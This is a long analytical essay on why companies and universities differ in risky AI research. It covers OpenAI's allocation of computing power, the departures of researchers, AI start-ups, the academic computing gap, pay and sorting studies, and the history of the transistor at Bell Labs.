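Companies do more basic research than the economics alone would suggest. The economist Nathan Rosenberg asked in 1990 why some do it, and AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises his answers. Basic research can be profitable for companies that plan far enough ahead, so established firms are more likely to do it, though venture capitalists may back smaller firms that take the same risk. Some companies make basic discoveries by accident while looking for something practical. Others want to keep up with a research community, which is easiest for people who take part in it. A company that sells to one very large customer, such as a government, can use its research to show that it is competent.

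The third reason probably matters most in AI. A company that does no research of its own may not understand its rivals' discoveries well enough to use them, so the ease of copying can be a reason to do more research. But research done for this purpose follows what others are doing, so it gives a company little reason to support an idea that nobody else is working on.

*A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) reports that basic and applied research fell from 28 percent of American corporate research and development in 1985 to less than 20 percent in 2015. The rest is development, the work of turning known science into products. The share fell because established companies did less research and new companies never did much. The paper suggests that universities and start-ups now supply ideas that companies once had to produce themselves. The number of start-ups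 based on university inventions rose from fewer than 200 in 1995 to more than 900 in 2015.

A company that closes a research lab for this reason isn't necessarily short-sighted, because it may be able to buy the same ideas more cheaply. The figures also stop before the recent growth of AI companies, some of which spend heavily on research.

### Computing power at OpenAI

Critics argue that today's AI companies are under pressure from rivals and investors to show progress soon. A company doesn't have enough chips for every experiment, so its executives give them to the established line of work. An unusual idea then gets too little computing for a fair test, or loses what it has after a weak early result.

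OpenAI is the best-documented example. In February 2026 ten current and former employees told the Financial Times, in the article reprinted by The Irish Times, that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had to justify a $500 billion valuation to its investors. The previous December its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released a model that did better on independent benchmarks.

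Several people said that OpenAI often denied computing power to researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too little to find out whether an idea worked. Teams working on image and video models felt neglected. One person said that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year, and a former senior employee described feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

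Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research accounts for most of OpenAI's computing and investment, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" that look beyond any single product. He had described the process two months earlier in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every month or two, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them to guide how they allocate computing. Chen said that exploration takes more computing than training the models, and that the hardest decisions are about projects the company can't fund for now.

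Both accounts could be true. The employees complained about which subjects get computing, while Chen was describing how far ahead the research looks. An experiment with a new way to train language models can be long-term research in Chen's sense and still belong to the main line. Figures on computing by subject would do much to settle this, but neither side gave any. Neither side is disinterested, since some of the ten had left the company and part of Chen's job is to persuade researchers to join it.

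In Chen's description, a project has to justify itself at six to twelve rankings a year, while a professor with an NSF grant writes one annual report. Suppose an unusual project has a 5 percent chance of losing its computing at each ranking. Its chance of lasting a year is then 74 percent with six rankings and 54 percent with twelve. Frequent rankings could be a sensible way to clear out bad ideas, but an idea that needs eighteen months to show results is less likely to survive them.

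Executives can rank projects whose outcomes are fairly clear, but they cannot judge the prospects of one whose main result will be a surprise. Nelson came to think that he and Arrow had too readily treated uncertainty in research as a set of known odds. In many projects that economists have studied, nobody had imagined the path the work eventually took.

### The dispute over continual learning

The most prominent researcher to leave was Jerry Tworek, who joined OpenAI in 2019. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* reports that he ran the team working on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. He wanted to turn to continual learning, the problem that the training method in the earlier example was meant to solve.

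People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders turned down his requests for more computing power and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026.

This is weak evidence that OpenAI punishes failure, because nothing had failed. Two experienced researchers disagreed about which research to pursue, and the one who controlled the computing got his way. Language models have kept improving quickly since then, which lends some support to Pachocki's judgement but doesn't show whether Tworek's approach would have worked. The case is better evidence for the narrower complaint that a company researcher has very few people to ask for resources, though a professor would probably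 not have found a funder with nearly as much computing as OpenAI.

OpenAI had also backed an earlier gamble that Tworek worked on. Chen's main example of the company's boldness is its decision, more than two years before the interview, to work on reasoning in language models. He says the bet was very unpopular at the time because existing methods were going so well. The same company, with some of the same people, supported one unfashionable idea and turned down another. It may have become more cautious as it grew, or the second idea may have been worse.

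### Why Tworek thinks companies have become cautious

Tworek explained why he left OpenAI in a podcast interview, Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said that companies must keep showing that their models are strong to keep users and justify their spending on chips. He also said that they divide researchers into teams with fixed responsibilities, which makes it hard to work across teams. Because all the major labs are refining the same Transformer technology, he argued, someone with an unusual idea can't easily pursue it by moving to a competitor.

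He also blames high pay, which he thinks makes researchers afraid to risk their jobs, so they look for short-term successes. The risk depends on how much worse the next job would be, not on high pay alone, which also makes failure easier to bear. A researcher who earns $2 million and could get $1.8 million from a rival loses $200,000 a year by being dismissed. If the next best offer is $300,000, the loss is $1.7 million a year.

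Losing a job probably does little harm to well-known researchers. In January 2026, three researchers who had left OpenAI to help start Thinking Machines Lab returned to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026), and Tworek soon had investors interested in a new company. Junior researchers have less to bargain with. Losing a job also costs more when an employee forfeits shares by leaving early. OpenAI has reportedly dropped a holding period on new employees' shares, which The Decoder suggests might encourage people to take more risks.

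Tworek's two complaints are stronger together. If every lab wants people who can improve the same kind of model, a researcher who has done that for three years can get another job more quickly than one who spent those years on a different design that didn't work. High pay would then encourage people to stay close to the dominant approach, even if no company ever dismissed anyone for a failure.

### Meta's cuts and limits on publishing

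In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 positions from its AI organisation, including some at FAIR, its long-established lab for fundamental research. It spared the new group that was building its next large models. Meta said that smaller teams would make decisions faster, and it encouraged the people affected to apply for other jobs in the company. Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR, left soon afterwards to start his own company.

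Meta wasn't short of money for researchers. By Chen's account, it had tried that year to hire half of the people who reported directly to him. The cuts also affected product and infrastructure teams, so they were not aimed only at basic research. But they do show that a company can decide within a few months that a whole style of research matters less, and that the people who do it can lose their jobs as a result. A university would find it very difficult to cut tenured professors this way, though it can fairly easily cut researchers on short contracts.

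Companies have also become more reluctant to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to wait six months before publishing papers on generative AI that it considered strategic. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI's economic research team in 2025, suggested that OpenAI was moving away from impartial research and towards work that promoted the company.

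Arrow's argument predicts that companies will hold back papers, since secrecy is one way to keep more of the gain from a discovery. Secrecy also makes failure more damaging for researchers. Someone who leaves a university after a failed project can at least show people the code and an unpublished draft, while a company researcher may be unable to show anything, including the successes that would have made up for the failure.

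### Scaling as a low-risk investment

In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, meaning training ever larger models with more data and more chips. According to the summary on summaries.pages.dev, he said that scaling gave companies a low-risk way to invest in computing and data, an explanation that doesn't assume they were timid.

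A large bet can have a low project risk. This helps to answer the most common reply to the charge of caution, which is that AI companies make some of the largest bets in business. Suppose a company can spend $1 billion on a larger model that has a 90 percent chance of being better than the last one, or $10 million on a new method that has a 20 percent chance of working. On average, the company would lose $100 million to failure on the larger model and $8 million on the new method. But the larger model's project risk is only 10 percent, compared with 80 percent for the new method. Investors may well prefer the larger model despite its higher average loss, because they can predict what they are paying for.

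Sutskever stands to benefit from this argument, since he now runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that depends on research mattering again. His account of the field's history is also a little too simple, because OpenAI worked on reasoning in the middle of the age of scaling.

### Stopping a project and punishing a person

Much of the complaint about companies is that they stop projects early. If the people on those projects keep their jobs and salaries, early stopping can let a company take more risk. Arrow explained in 1962 that nobody has a clear idea at the start of an investigation which approach is best, so it makes sense to begin with a wide variety and gradually drop the less promising ones as information comes in.

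Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing, and each idea has a one-in-five chance of working. A full test of an idea takes 10 units. If the lab runs every test to completion, it can try ten ideas and expect two successes.

Alternatively, the lab can spend 2 units on a pilot of each idea, and the other 8 only if the pilot looks promising. Pilots are unreliable, so suppose that 75 percent of the good ideas look promising, and so do 25 percent of the bad ones. Then 35 percent of all ideas go on to the full test, and the lab spends an average of 2 + (0.35 × 8), or 4.8 units, per idea. It can now try about 21 ideas and expect 3.1 successes.

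The lab that stops projects early therefore starts twice as many and has 50 percent more successes. It also has more failures, about 18 compared with eight. It drops roughly one good idea, and a critic could correctly say the company abandoned that discovery too soon.

Staged funding also makes long shots more attractive. If the lab pays for every test in full, ideas with a one-in-twenty chance of working are the better choice only if they are worth four times as much as the others when they succeed. With the same pilots, they need to be worth only 3.5 times as much, because the lab identifies most of the failures through inexpensive tests.

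This depends on good ideas looking promising in pilots more often than bad ones. If both were equally likely to look promising, the lab would expect only 1.5 successes, fewer than from running ten full tests. At these costs, if a quarter of bad ideas pass the pilots, at least 43 percent of good ones must pass for the pilots to be worth running. The most original ideas are the most likely to fall below that rate, because a new design often starts out behind a system that people have spent years tuning, as neural networks did in speech recognition. So a company that stops projects early could be very good at finding improvements to language models but bad at finding whatever replaces them.

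The other condition is that the company doesn't punish researchers when their projects are stopped. In this example the lab stops 65 percent of ideas after the pilot. Someone who starts four projects a year will have two or three stopped, and if each one counts against them, they will soon propose only ideas that are sure to pass. Ederer and Manso's lemonade-stand experiment supports this, since people threatened with termination explored much less.

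Chen's comments suggest that OpenAI tolerates at least some failure. He said that some of its best researchers come up with huge numbers of ideas, many of them bad, and then produce something phenomenal just as he is starting to doubt whether they are worth it. His doubts also suggest that this tolerance has limits.

Many university advisers run pilots too. But a doctoral student who drops three ideas in two years has used up a large part of the doctorate, while a company researcher who does the same has been paid and can start on a fourth.

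### How much a company can insure itself

Large companies have another advantage, which people who make this complaint tend to overlook. Arrow pointed out that a corporation with many projects, each small compared with its revenue, can act as its own insurer. A professor who runs three projects, each with a one-in-five chance of success, has a 51 percent chance that all three fail. A company with 300 such projects can expect about 60 successes and will nearly always have between 45 and 75, so it has much less reason to worry about any one failure.

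That calculation assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently. If most of the 300 are ways of improving the same kind of model, a fault in the basic approach would affect nearly all of them. Arrow himself called this form of insurance "only an imperfect solution". If Tworek is right that the major labs all work on the same technology, a fault in that technology would affect them all, so the industry as a whole is less well insured than it looks.

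### Research start-ups

Researchers who can't do unusual work at a frontier lab can increasingly raise money to do it elsewhere. Fortune (2026) uses the word "neolab" for new companies that hope to repeat the success of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of them with quite different methods.

Tworek founded Core Automation shortly after leaving OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the company is developing learning algorithms that go beyond current training methods, and designs that it hopes will scale better than Transformers. It also plans to have small teams work with AI agents and to automate much of its own research. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was trying to raise up to $500 million and had hired people from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

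The Decoder reported that Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million for research on models that need far less data, which may mean replacing the basic way neural networks learn. Adaption Labs, co-founded by the AI researcher Sara Hooker, raised $50 million to build systems that adapt efficiently to the task at hand. Hooker argues that making models larger is bringing diminishing returns. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by late 2025 while disclosing little about its methods.

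Investors have put large sums into these companies for work that a frontier lab turned down or would probably have ranked low, which weakens the claim that industry won't pay for uncertain ideas. Flapping Airplanes raised as much as an NSF grant of $200,000 a year would provide in 900 years. If "companies" includes start-ups, the private sector as a whole may tolerate a good deal of project risk, even though each established company is cautious.

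Large firms in other industries often leave much of the inventing to start-ups and then buy or work with the successful ones. In the model of this arrangement that Arora and colleagues propose, several start-ups can try different approaches to the same problem, so the failure of one matters less. But when start-ups are plentiful, large firms can rely on them too much. A large firm still profits from bringing a start-up's invention to market even when several others have made something similar, so it may neglect kinds of research that only a large organisation can do.

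The start-ups' fundraising reflects investors' hopes, and the companies have had little time to produce results. Core Automation had no product, public interface or price list in May 2026, according to Sacra's *Core Automation* (2026). That reveals almost nothing about the quality of its research, since a company that expects to spend years on a hard problem would have nothing to sell after a few months. But it does mean that nobody can yet tell whether OpenAI was wrong to turn down Tworek's idea.

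The start-ups also have trouble keeping people. Besides the three researchers who returned to OpenAI, Thinking Machines lost another co-founder, Lilian Weng, in the summer of 2026. A university lab would survive losing a few students, but a small company can depend heavily on the people whose reputations attracted investors.

Keeping investors patient may be a greater difficulty. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and took about ten years to produce a system of major practical use, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Google had owned DeepMind for six of those years and could pay for the research out of its advertising profits. Most of the new companies have no such owner and will have to persuade investors to fund them again every year or two with whatever they have found by then.

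## Computing power, pay and who joins: explanations other than incentives

Companies have far more computing power than universities. They also pay more, so they may attract a different kind of researcher, an effect called sorting. Either difference could give company papers more citations and less novelty, even if companies and universities treated success and failure in the same way.

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when a researcher's circumstances change:

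| Explanation | A researcher moves from a university to a company | A university researcher gets much more computing |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Topics and risk-taking change | Little changes, because the same people still judge the work |
| Resources | The work changes, because larger experiments are now possible | The work starts to resemble company research |
| Sorting | Little changes, because the researcher already worked that way | Little changes |

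When researchers change employers, their incentives and resources change at the same time, so studying these moves can't separate the effects of the two. Studying researchers who get more computing power while staying at a university can separate them.

### The computing gap

Complaints that universities lack computing power predate ChatGPT. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) called the problem the "compute divide". They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities had increased their participation since deep learning's sudden success in 2012. The divide therefore also separated top universities from less prestigious ones.

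Ahmed and Wahed followed this with a 2023 paper in Science, written with Thompson. By then companies were building the largest AI model of the year 96 percent of the time, and their models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, according to Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. Thompson contrasted AI with drug research, where universities can identify drug targets at reasonable cost and leave the expensive trials to companies. He argued that AI work is harder to divide this way because developers have to build new functions on top of an entire existing model.

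In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined how the gap in computing power affects what academics study, using about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 across 25 subfields of machine learning. When words such as "GPU" (the specialised chip that trains AI models) and "large-scale" became 10 percent more common in a subfield's abstracts, the share of papers by academic-only teams fell by 1.73 percent, and by 2.76 percent in language modelling.

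If companies start publishing heavily in a subfield, the academic share of papers drops even when academics write as many as before, so a falling share doesn't show that academics left.

Besiroglu and colleagues also argue that academics increasingly study models that companies built. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. But the 2021 total was 65, about 3 percent of the conference's papers, and it includes papers by company teams.

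Besiroglu and colleagues found that, at NeurIPS in 2021, teams with company authors reported using hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did, and around 30 percent of the company teams had a better set-up than the best academic one. They attribute the gap to money, and to universities' lack of engineers who can run large clusters. They also suggest that academics may need less computing, because a small improvement in a well-explored area is valuable to a company but offers little new science. This suggestion is nearly the opposite of the careerist critique, and if it is right, a lack of money doesn't explain every small academic experiment.

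More recent figures show that companies have far more chips than universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Harvard bought 384 of Nvidia's H100s, then the best GPU available, and Princeton announced an order for 300. The same week, Meta announced an order for 350,000. Meta also needs its chips to run its products, but its researchers' share would still be far more than Princeton has.

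*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers on language processing from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2025 papers that reported their GPU count, only 11.7 percent used nine or more. Papers with company authors reported more computing power, but computing power did little to help predict which papers would be widely cited.

The link with computing power is somewhat stronger for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that institutions with more processing power produced more papers, especially if they were companies, and that their papers had some advantage in citations. Some institutions with modest computing power also produced highly cited papers. Computing power may therefore explain part of the companies' lead in citations, but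 it is uncertain which causes which, since successful labs also find it easier to get chips.

### What academics do with more computing

The best test of the resources explanation comes from outside AI. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied 711 projects that used XSEDE, an NSF-funded network of American supercomputers. Academics applied for time, and a committee estimated how much each project needed. Demand always exceeded supply, so every quarter the programme reduced the recommended amounts by a formula. How much time a project lost therefore depended partly on how much others had requested that quarter, which was unrelated to the project's quality.

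On average, a 10 percent larger allocation of computing time led to 15 percent more papers. Researchers who got more time also moved to newer and less popular topics, including ones they hadn't worked on before. Their papers appeared in journals of the same quality but got fewer citations.

Company AI papers are more cited and less novel than academic ones, so the resources explanation predicts that extra computing would make academic papers more cited and less novel. Instead, it made them less cited and more unusual. If this result carries over to AI, lack of computing can't be the reason academic papers are novel, and academics with more of it would produce research even less like that of companies.

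The finding about supercomputer time may not apply to AI research. The projects came from many sciences, and the differences in allocation were presumably tiny compared with the gap in computing power between universities and large companies, which Klyman and colleagues put at more than a thousandfold. More supercomputer time lets a team finish its simulations, but a thousand times more would let it train a frontier model, an option few academics have ever had.

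Boudou and McKeon also suggest that more computing power makes academics more willing to accept career risk. If each idea has a one-in-five chance of working, a student with enough computing power to test five ideas has about a 33 percent chance that all of them fail, compared with 80 percent for a student who can test only one. A shortage of computing power can therefore cause the caution that critics blame on academic careers, so the resources and incentives explanations are harder to separate than they appear in the table.

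Public computing programmes for AI have not yet produced comparable evidence. ACCESS, which replaced XSEDE in 2022, had given computing time to 58,952 users by June 2026 and reported a 900 percent increase in AI-related project activity. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, an article on the grants-advice site Granted AI, reports that NSF has also awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre for the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot to share computing power with researchers. Usage figures show that academics want computing power, but they do not measure how the academics' work would have differed without it.

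National machines also mostly serve universities that already do a lot of research. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023. If public computing mainly reaches researchers who already had the most resources, we can learn little from it about what other researchers lack.

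### Pay and who leaves

Sorting can matter only if people have reasons to choose one employer over the other, and pay is the obvious one. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publication records to US Census Bureau earnings records for 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. It counts people as AI researchers if they published more in AI or a neighbouring field, such as data science, than in any other. By 2019, 68 percent of them worked in industry, up from 48 percent in 2001.

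The top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. The top 1 percent in universities went from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap at the top grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million, and it is probably larger because the earnings records leave out unexercised share options. The gap is much smaller for most people. Men in industry averaged about $158,000 a year between 2011 and 2021, compared with $93,000 for men in universities.

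Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22 percent after inflation over the two decades, probably in large part because the field attracted many doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn little. The fall may therefore be a weaker reason to leave than it appears.

About 2.2 percent of academic AI researchers moved to industry each year around 2010, and 3.4 percent by the early 2020s. The rate for those under 40 rose from 4.4 to 6.6 percent. About 70 percent of those who left were still in industry five years later.

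After 2017, more young researchers went to established companies, which Akcigit and colleagues define as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Moves to other companies stayed flat. The team connects this with Google's publication of the Transformer in 2017, but the age threshold may account for some of the increase. Google, founded in 1998, would not have counted as established until about 2018. The data end before ChatGPT's release, so they don't include the largest pay offers.

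Companies hire selectively from the people willing to leave. The earlier study of 143,000 researchers found that those who move tend to be young and highly cited. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 paper in which such researchers were about 100 times as likely to leave as an average academic with ten years' experience. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed about 150,000 computer scientists and found that those who later joined one of six big technology companies were already publishing almost twice as much at the main AI conferences as those who later took tenure-track jobs.

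Miserocchi and colleagues also tested whether having a paper accepted makes companies more likely to hire a researcher. ICLR makes rejected submissions and their reviews public, so the team could compare first-time authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers had similar scores but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. Among students and postdocs, the increase after three years was 9.4 points.

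This is good evidence for Milanfar's complaint that company jobs also depend on conference acceptances. Acceptance made men more likely to join the big companies, while it made women about 7 percentage points more likely to get a tenure-track job after one to two years. That estimate is based on only 728 women, but it suggests that who goes into industry or academia depends on more than research taste or ability.

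### Lower pay for the freedom to publish

Some scientists accept less money to keep publishing. The economist Scott Stern (2004) compared several job offers that each biologist had received, so that differences in ability wouldn't distort the result. Employers that let their scientists publish and pursue their own questions offered lower pay. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) discusses this alongside the converse argument, that companies pay researchers more in exchange for the right to choose their topics.

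Not everyone values publishing this highly. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed doctoral students in science and engineering and found that the pay they would give up to publish varied a good deal. The sorting explanation depends on this variation. If the people who care most about open research stay in universities, the two sectors will produce different work even if neither changes anyone's behaviour.

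AI researchers who stay in universities give up more pay than most scientists do. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers who moved to industry ended up earning 63 percent more than similar ones who moved between universities, compared with 23 percent more for scientists in general. At that rate, an AI researcher who stays on a salary of $100,000 gives up about $63,000 a year. Staying also lets those with tenure keep it, and perhaps lets researchers teach or live in a particular town, so the $63,000 overstates the pay they give up for the freedom to publish.

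Some researchers work in both academia and industry. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5 percent of academic AI researchers held a second job, up from 9.9 percent before. The true share is probably higher because the records omit most consulting.

### The same people in two settings

Differences in who joins industry don't explain everything, because researchers' output changes after they move there. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities for industry with similar people who moved from one university to another. Three years later, those in industry were publishing 64 percent fewer papers than the comparison group and receiving more than six times as many patents. Few of them patented even so, as the share with a patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, to roughly 10 percent.

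"Industry" in this study means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals, so some of the movers may have stopped doing research. Miserocchi and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only the six technology companies, and found a similar fall. Five years after the move, people at those companies were publishing 57 percent less than people who had taken tenure-track jobs. Their AI papers fell by 46 percent and their other computer science papers by 65 percent.

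Companies keep some of their research secret, so fewer papers need not mean less research. The mix of papers is more informative than the number. After joining the big companies, people became more likely to write highly cited AI papers and less likely to write highly cited papers in other areas. Differences in who joins can't explain this change, because it happened in the same people, but incentives or resources could.

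In the study of 143,000 researchers, the work of those who left universities for companies became less novel and had less impact. This is hard to reconcile with the careerist critique, because if academic careers make people timid, leaving a university should make them bolder. In an earlier version of the study, described in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), citations first rose after the move, so the benefit of a company's resources or name may be temporary.

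Yue studied 3,965 AI researchers who held university and company posts at the same time, and compared the papers each wrote with the two teams. This avoids the problem that people change as they get older. In the field as a whole, papers with company involvement at top conferences averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for other papers. For the same researcher, company involvement raised citations by only 12 to 44 percent, adjusted for field. Even if the highest estimate is applied to the raw averages, a company paper with 115 citations would have had about 80 without the company, so more than half of the gap would come from who writes the papers.

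Sorting therefore seems to explain most of the citation gap. Liang and colleagues removed much less of the gap by controlling for authors' experience and citation records, but those records are a cruder way to account for ability than following the same person over time.

Yue attributes the rest to resources. Company involvement had a larger effect at the top of the citation range, and made a paper 54 percent more likely to be among the 5 percent most cited. Yue's example is a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google on distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Researchers at Cornell had developed the idea nearly a decade earlier, but Google's data and computing power let Hinton's team extend it to neural networks and show that it worked at scale. A conference rejected the Google paper, but it had more than 14,000 citations by May 2023.

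The effect was also larger at companies with more resources, but Yue measured resources by how many other papers the company published that year. A company that publishes a lot is famous, and people may cite its papers for that reason. Researchers with two posts might also save their best ideas for the company team.

With their company teams, the same people also worked more on engineering and language processing and less on medicine, biochemistry and physics. This supports the incentives explanation, or at least its claim that companies choose topics that suit their business. Such narrowing would also lower a paper's atypicality, so some of the novelty gap probably comes from the employer rather than the person.

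### Predictions that remain untested

None of these studies measures whether the same person takes more risk at a university or at a company, the main point in dispute. Researchers could adapt the method Azoulay and colleagues used to study Howard Hughes investigators, and compare the great successes and flops of people who moved to industry with those of people who changed universities. Company flops would be hard to count, because companies have even less reason to publish failures than successes.

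People who return from companies to universities would provide another test. If employers shape the work, these people should go back to publishing more papers and choosing less familiar topics. Their work should change much less if moving to industry only revealed what they already wanted to do, or if high pay made them permanently cautious, as Tworek's complaint might suggest. The Census data would show who went back, but Akcigit and colleagues didn't study this group separately.

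Testing the resources explanation would require an experiment with far more computing than XSEDE could offer. A funder could set aside a few very large allocations, invite academics to apply, and draw the winners at random from the proposals that reviewers consider sound. If the winners began to produce the kind of work companies do, computing would be the main constraint. If they used the computing to pursue more unusual topics, as the XSEDE researchers did, the difference between the sectors would come mostly from who works there and what their employers want.

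## Bell Labs

AI companies are too young to show what decades of steady corporate funding can produce, but Bell Labs, AT&T's central laboratory, has a much longer record. It opened in 1925 and served the national telephone system until the government broke up AT&T in 1984. Its researchers invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, and they also had expensive failures. Economists have measured what other inventors did when the government made AT&T share its patents and after the breakup.

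### Money from telephone customers

AT&T owned every stage of its business. Bell Labs designed the equipment, Western Electric manufactured it, and AT&T's operating companies bought it. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) report in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that in 1956 the group controlled 98 percent of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones.

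Regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs and earn a permitted return, so telephone customers paid for much of Bell Labs' research. Between 1966 and 1982, AT&T spent 2 to 3 percent of its revenue on research and development, equivalent to 40 to 60 cents of a $20 telephone bill.

Bell Labs grew from 6,000 people in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965. In the early 1980s it had about 25,000 people and an annual budget of $2 billion, or roughly $7 billion today, according to Gertner (2026) in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*. Most staff worked on development. Research made up only about a tenth of the organisation, according to Noll (2015) in *Memories, A Personal History of Bell Telephone Laboratories*.

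If research also took a tenth of the budget, it cost about $700 million a year in today's money. Safe Superintelligence alone has raised more than four times as much, but AI start-ups have no reason to expect the same amount every year for the next two decades.

Even at Bell Labs, funding wasn't guaranteed. Mervin Kelly, a physicist who became director of research in 1936 and was president from 1951 to 1959, twice offered AT&T his resignation because he thought it was underfunding important work. He got the money both times, Pierce (1975) recalls in *Mervin Joe Kelly*.

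### How the laboratory chose its work

Kelly explained the organisation in a lecture to the Royal Society in London in March 1950. He thought the public noticed basic research and mass production but missed the steps between them, and he called the whole sequence "organized creative technology". He divided the work before manufacture into three parts:

- Research and fundamental development looked for new knowledge, materials and methods, without a delivery date.
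- Systems engineering compared what the telephone companies needed with what research had made possible, and decided which projects were worth developing.
- Specific development turned those projects into designs that Western Electric could manufacture.

Bell Labs' systems engineers had to know both the telephone network and the research well enough to judge what a better amplifier would save and whether anyone could build one. Gertner says that Bell Labs counted something as an innovation only if it was used on a large scale and made a service better, cheaper or both.

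Vacuum tubes show how an operating problem could lead to a research question. A telephone signal fades as it travels, so long lines needed amplifiers built with these glass tubes, which had heated filaments. Kelly's group had raised the life of a tube from 1,000 hours to 80,000, but a line with 1,000 such tubes would still lose one about every three days, and all of them used power and gave off heat. Engineers could keep improving the tube, or researchers could ask whether a solid material might amplify a signal without a filament.

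Managers could judge this work because they had done it themselves. The laboratory's first four presidents, including Kelly, the third, all had doctorates and had done research. Pierce writes that Kelly would remember a year later what someone had shown him and was "almost ruthlessly intolerant of incompetence". This is close to the best arrangement in Gross and Bergstrom's model, in which an employer who can see effort protects people whose honest work fails. Pierce was a senior Bell Labs researcher writing a memorial, so he probably overstates how good a judge Kelly was, though he admits that Kelly's confident technical judgements could be wrong.

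### The transistor

A transistor is a small solid device in which a weak electrical signal controls a stronger one, so it can amplify like a vacuum tube or act as a switch. Kelly chose the general problem of replacing tubes and relays, the mechanical switches that connected calls. In 1936 he hired William Shockley, a new physics PhD from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Shockley later credited his first workable idea to Kelly's interest in new telephone devices and to recent theories about how copper oxide conducts current.

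Much of what Shockley needed came from universities. In the early 1930s academic physicists had used quantum mechanics to explain semiconductors, materials such as silicon and germanium whose ability to conduct depends heavily on impurities. In 1939 Shockley sketched a semiconductor amplifier, and he and his colleague Walter Brattain tried to build one from copper oxide. The device didn't work, and then the war interrupted them.

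World War II helped semiconductor research more than it hurt it. Radar receivers needed crystal detectors, so the government paid for much of the work on purer silicon and germanium at Bell Labs, Purdue University, the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere. By 1945 researchers had far better materials than Shockley had in 1939.

Kelly then formed a group of physicists, chemists and circuit specialists. Shockley expected that an electric field from a nearby metal plate would change the current in a thin slice of semiconductor, but the experiments showed almost no effect. In 1946 John Bardeen, a theorist who had recently joined, suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. The group spent most of the next two years studying surfaces, work only distantly related to building a telephone amplifier.

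In November 1947 Brattain found that a liquid on the surface could overcome the blockage. On 16 December he and Bardeen pressed two closely spaced gold contacts onto a piece of germanium and got amplification, by a different mechanism from the one they had been looking for. This was eight years after Shockley's sketch and about two and a half years after the group started.

A company that ranks its projects every month or two would have reviewed the surface work ten to twenty times between Bardeen's theory and the result. If the project had a 5 percent chance of being cancelled at each review, as assumed in the OpenAI example, it would have had a 36 to 60 percent chance of surviving.

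The first transistors were delicate, and no two behaved quite alike. Shockley, annoyed that he had missed the discovery, designed a sturdier version, the junction transistor, within weeks. It required very pure single crystals, which Gordon Teal, a Bell Labs chemist, grew with little encouragement from managers who thought ordinary material would do. Four years after the invention, the laboratory's *Present Status of Transistor Development* (1952) was still reporting work on reproducibility and reliability.

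Gertner writes that in March 1955 Morris Tanenbaum, who was trying to replace germanium with silicon, went back to the laboratory one evening after months of frustration and tried a different way of attaching the wires. It worked, and he wrote in his notebook that the device "should be a cinch to make". AT&T opened its first large electronic telephone exchange in 1965, twenty-nine years after Kelly hired Shockley.

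### Information theory

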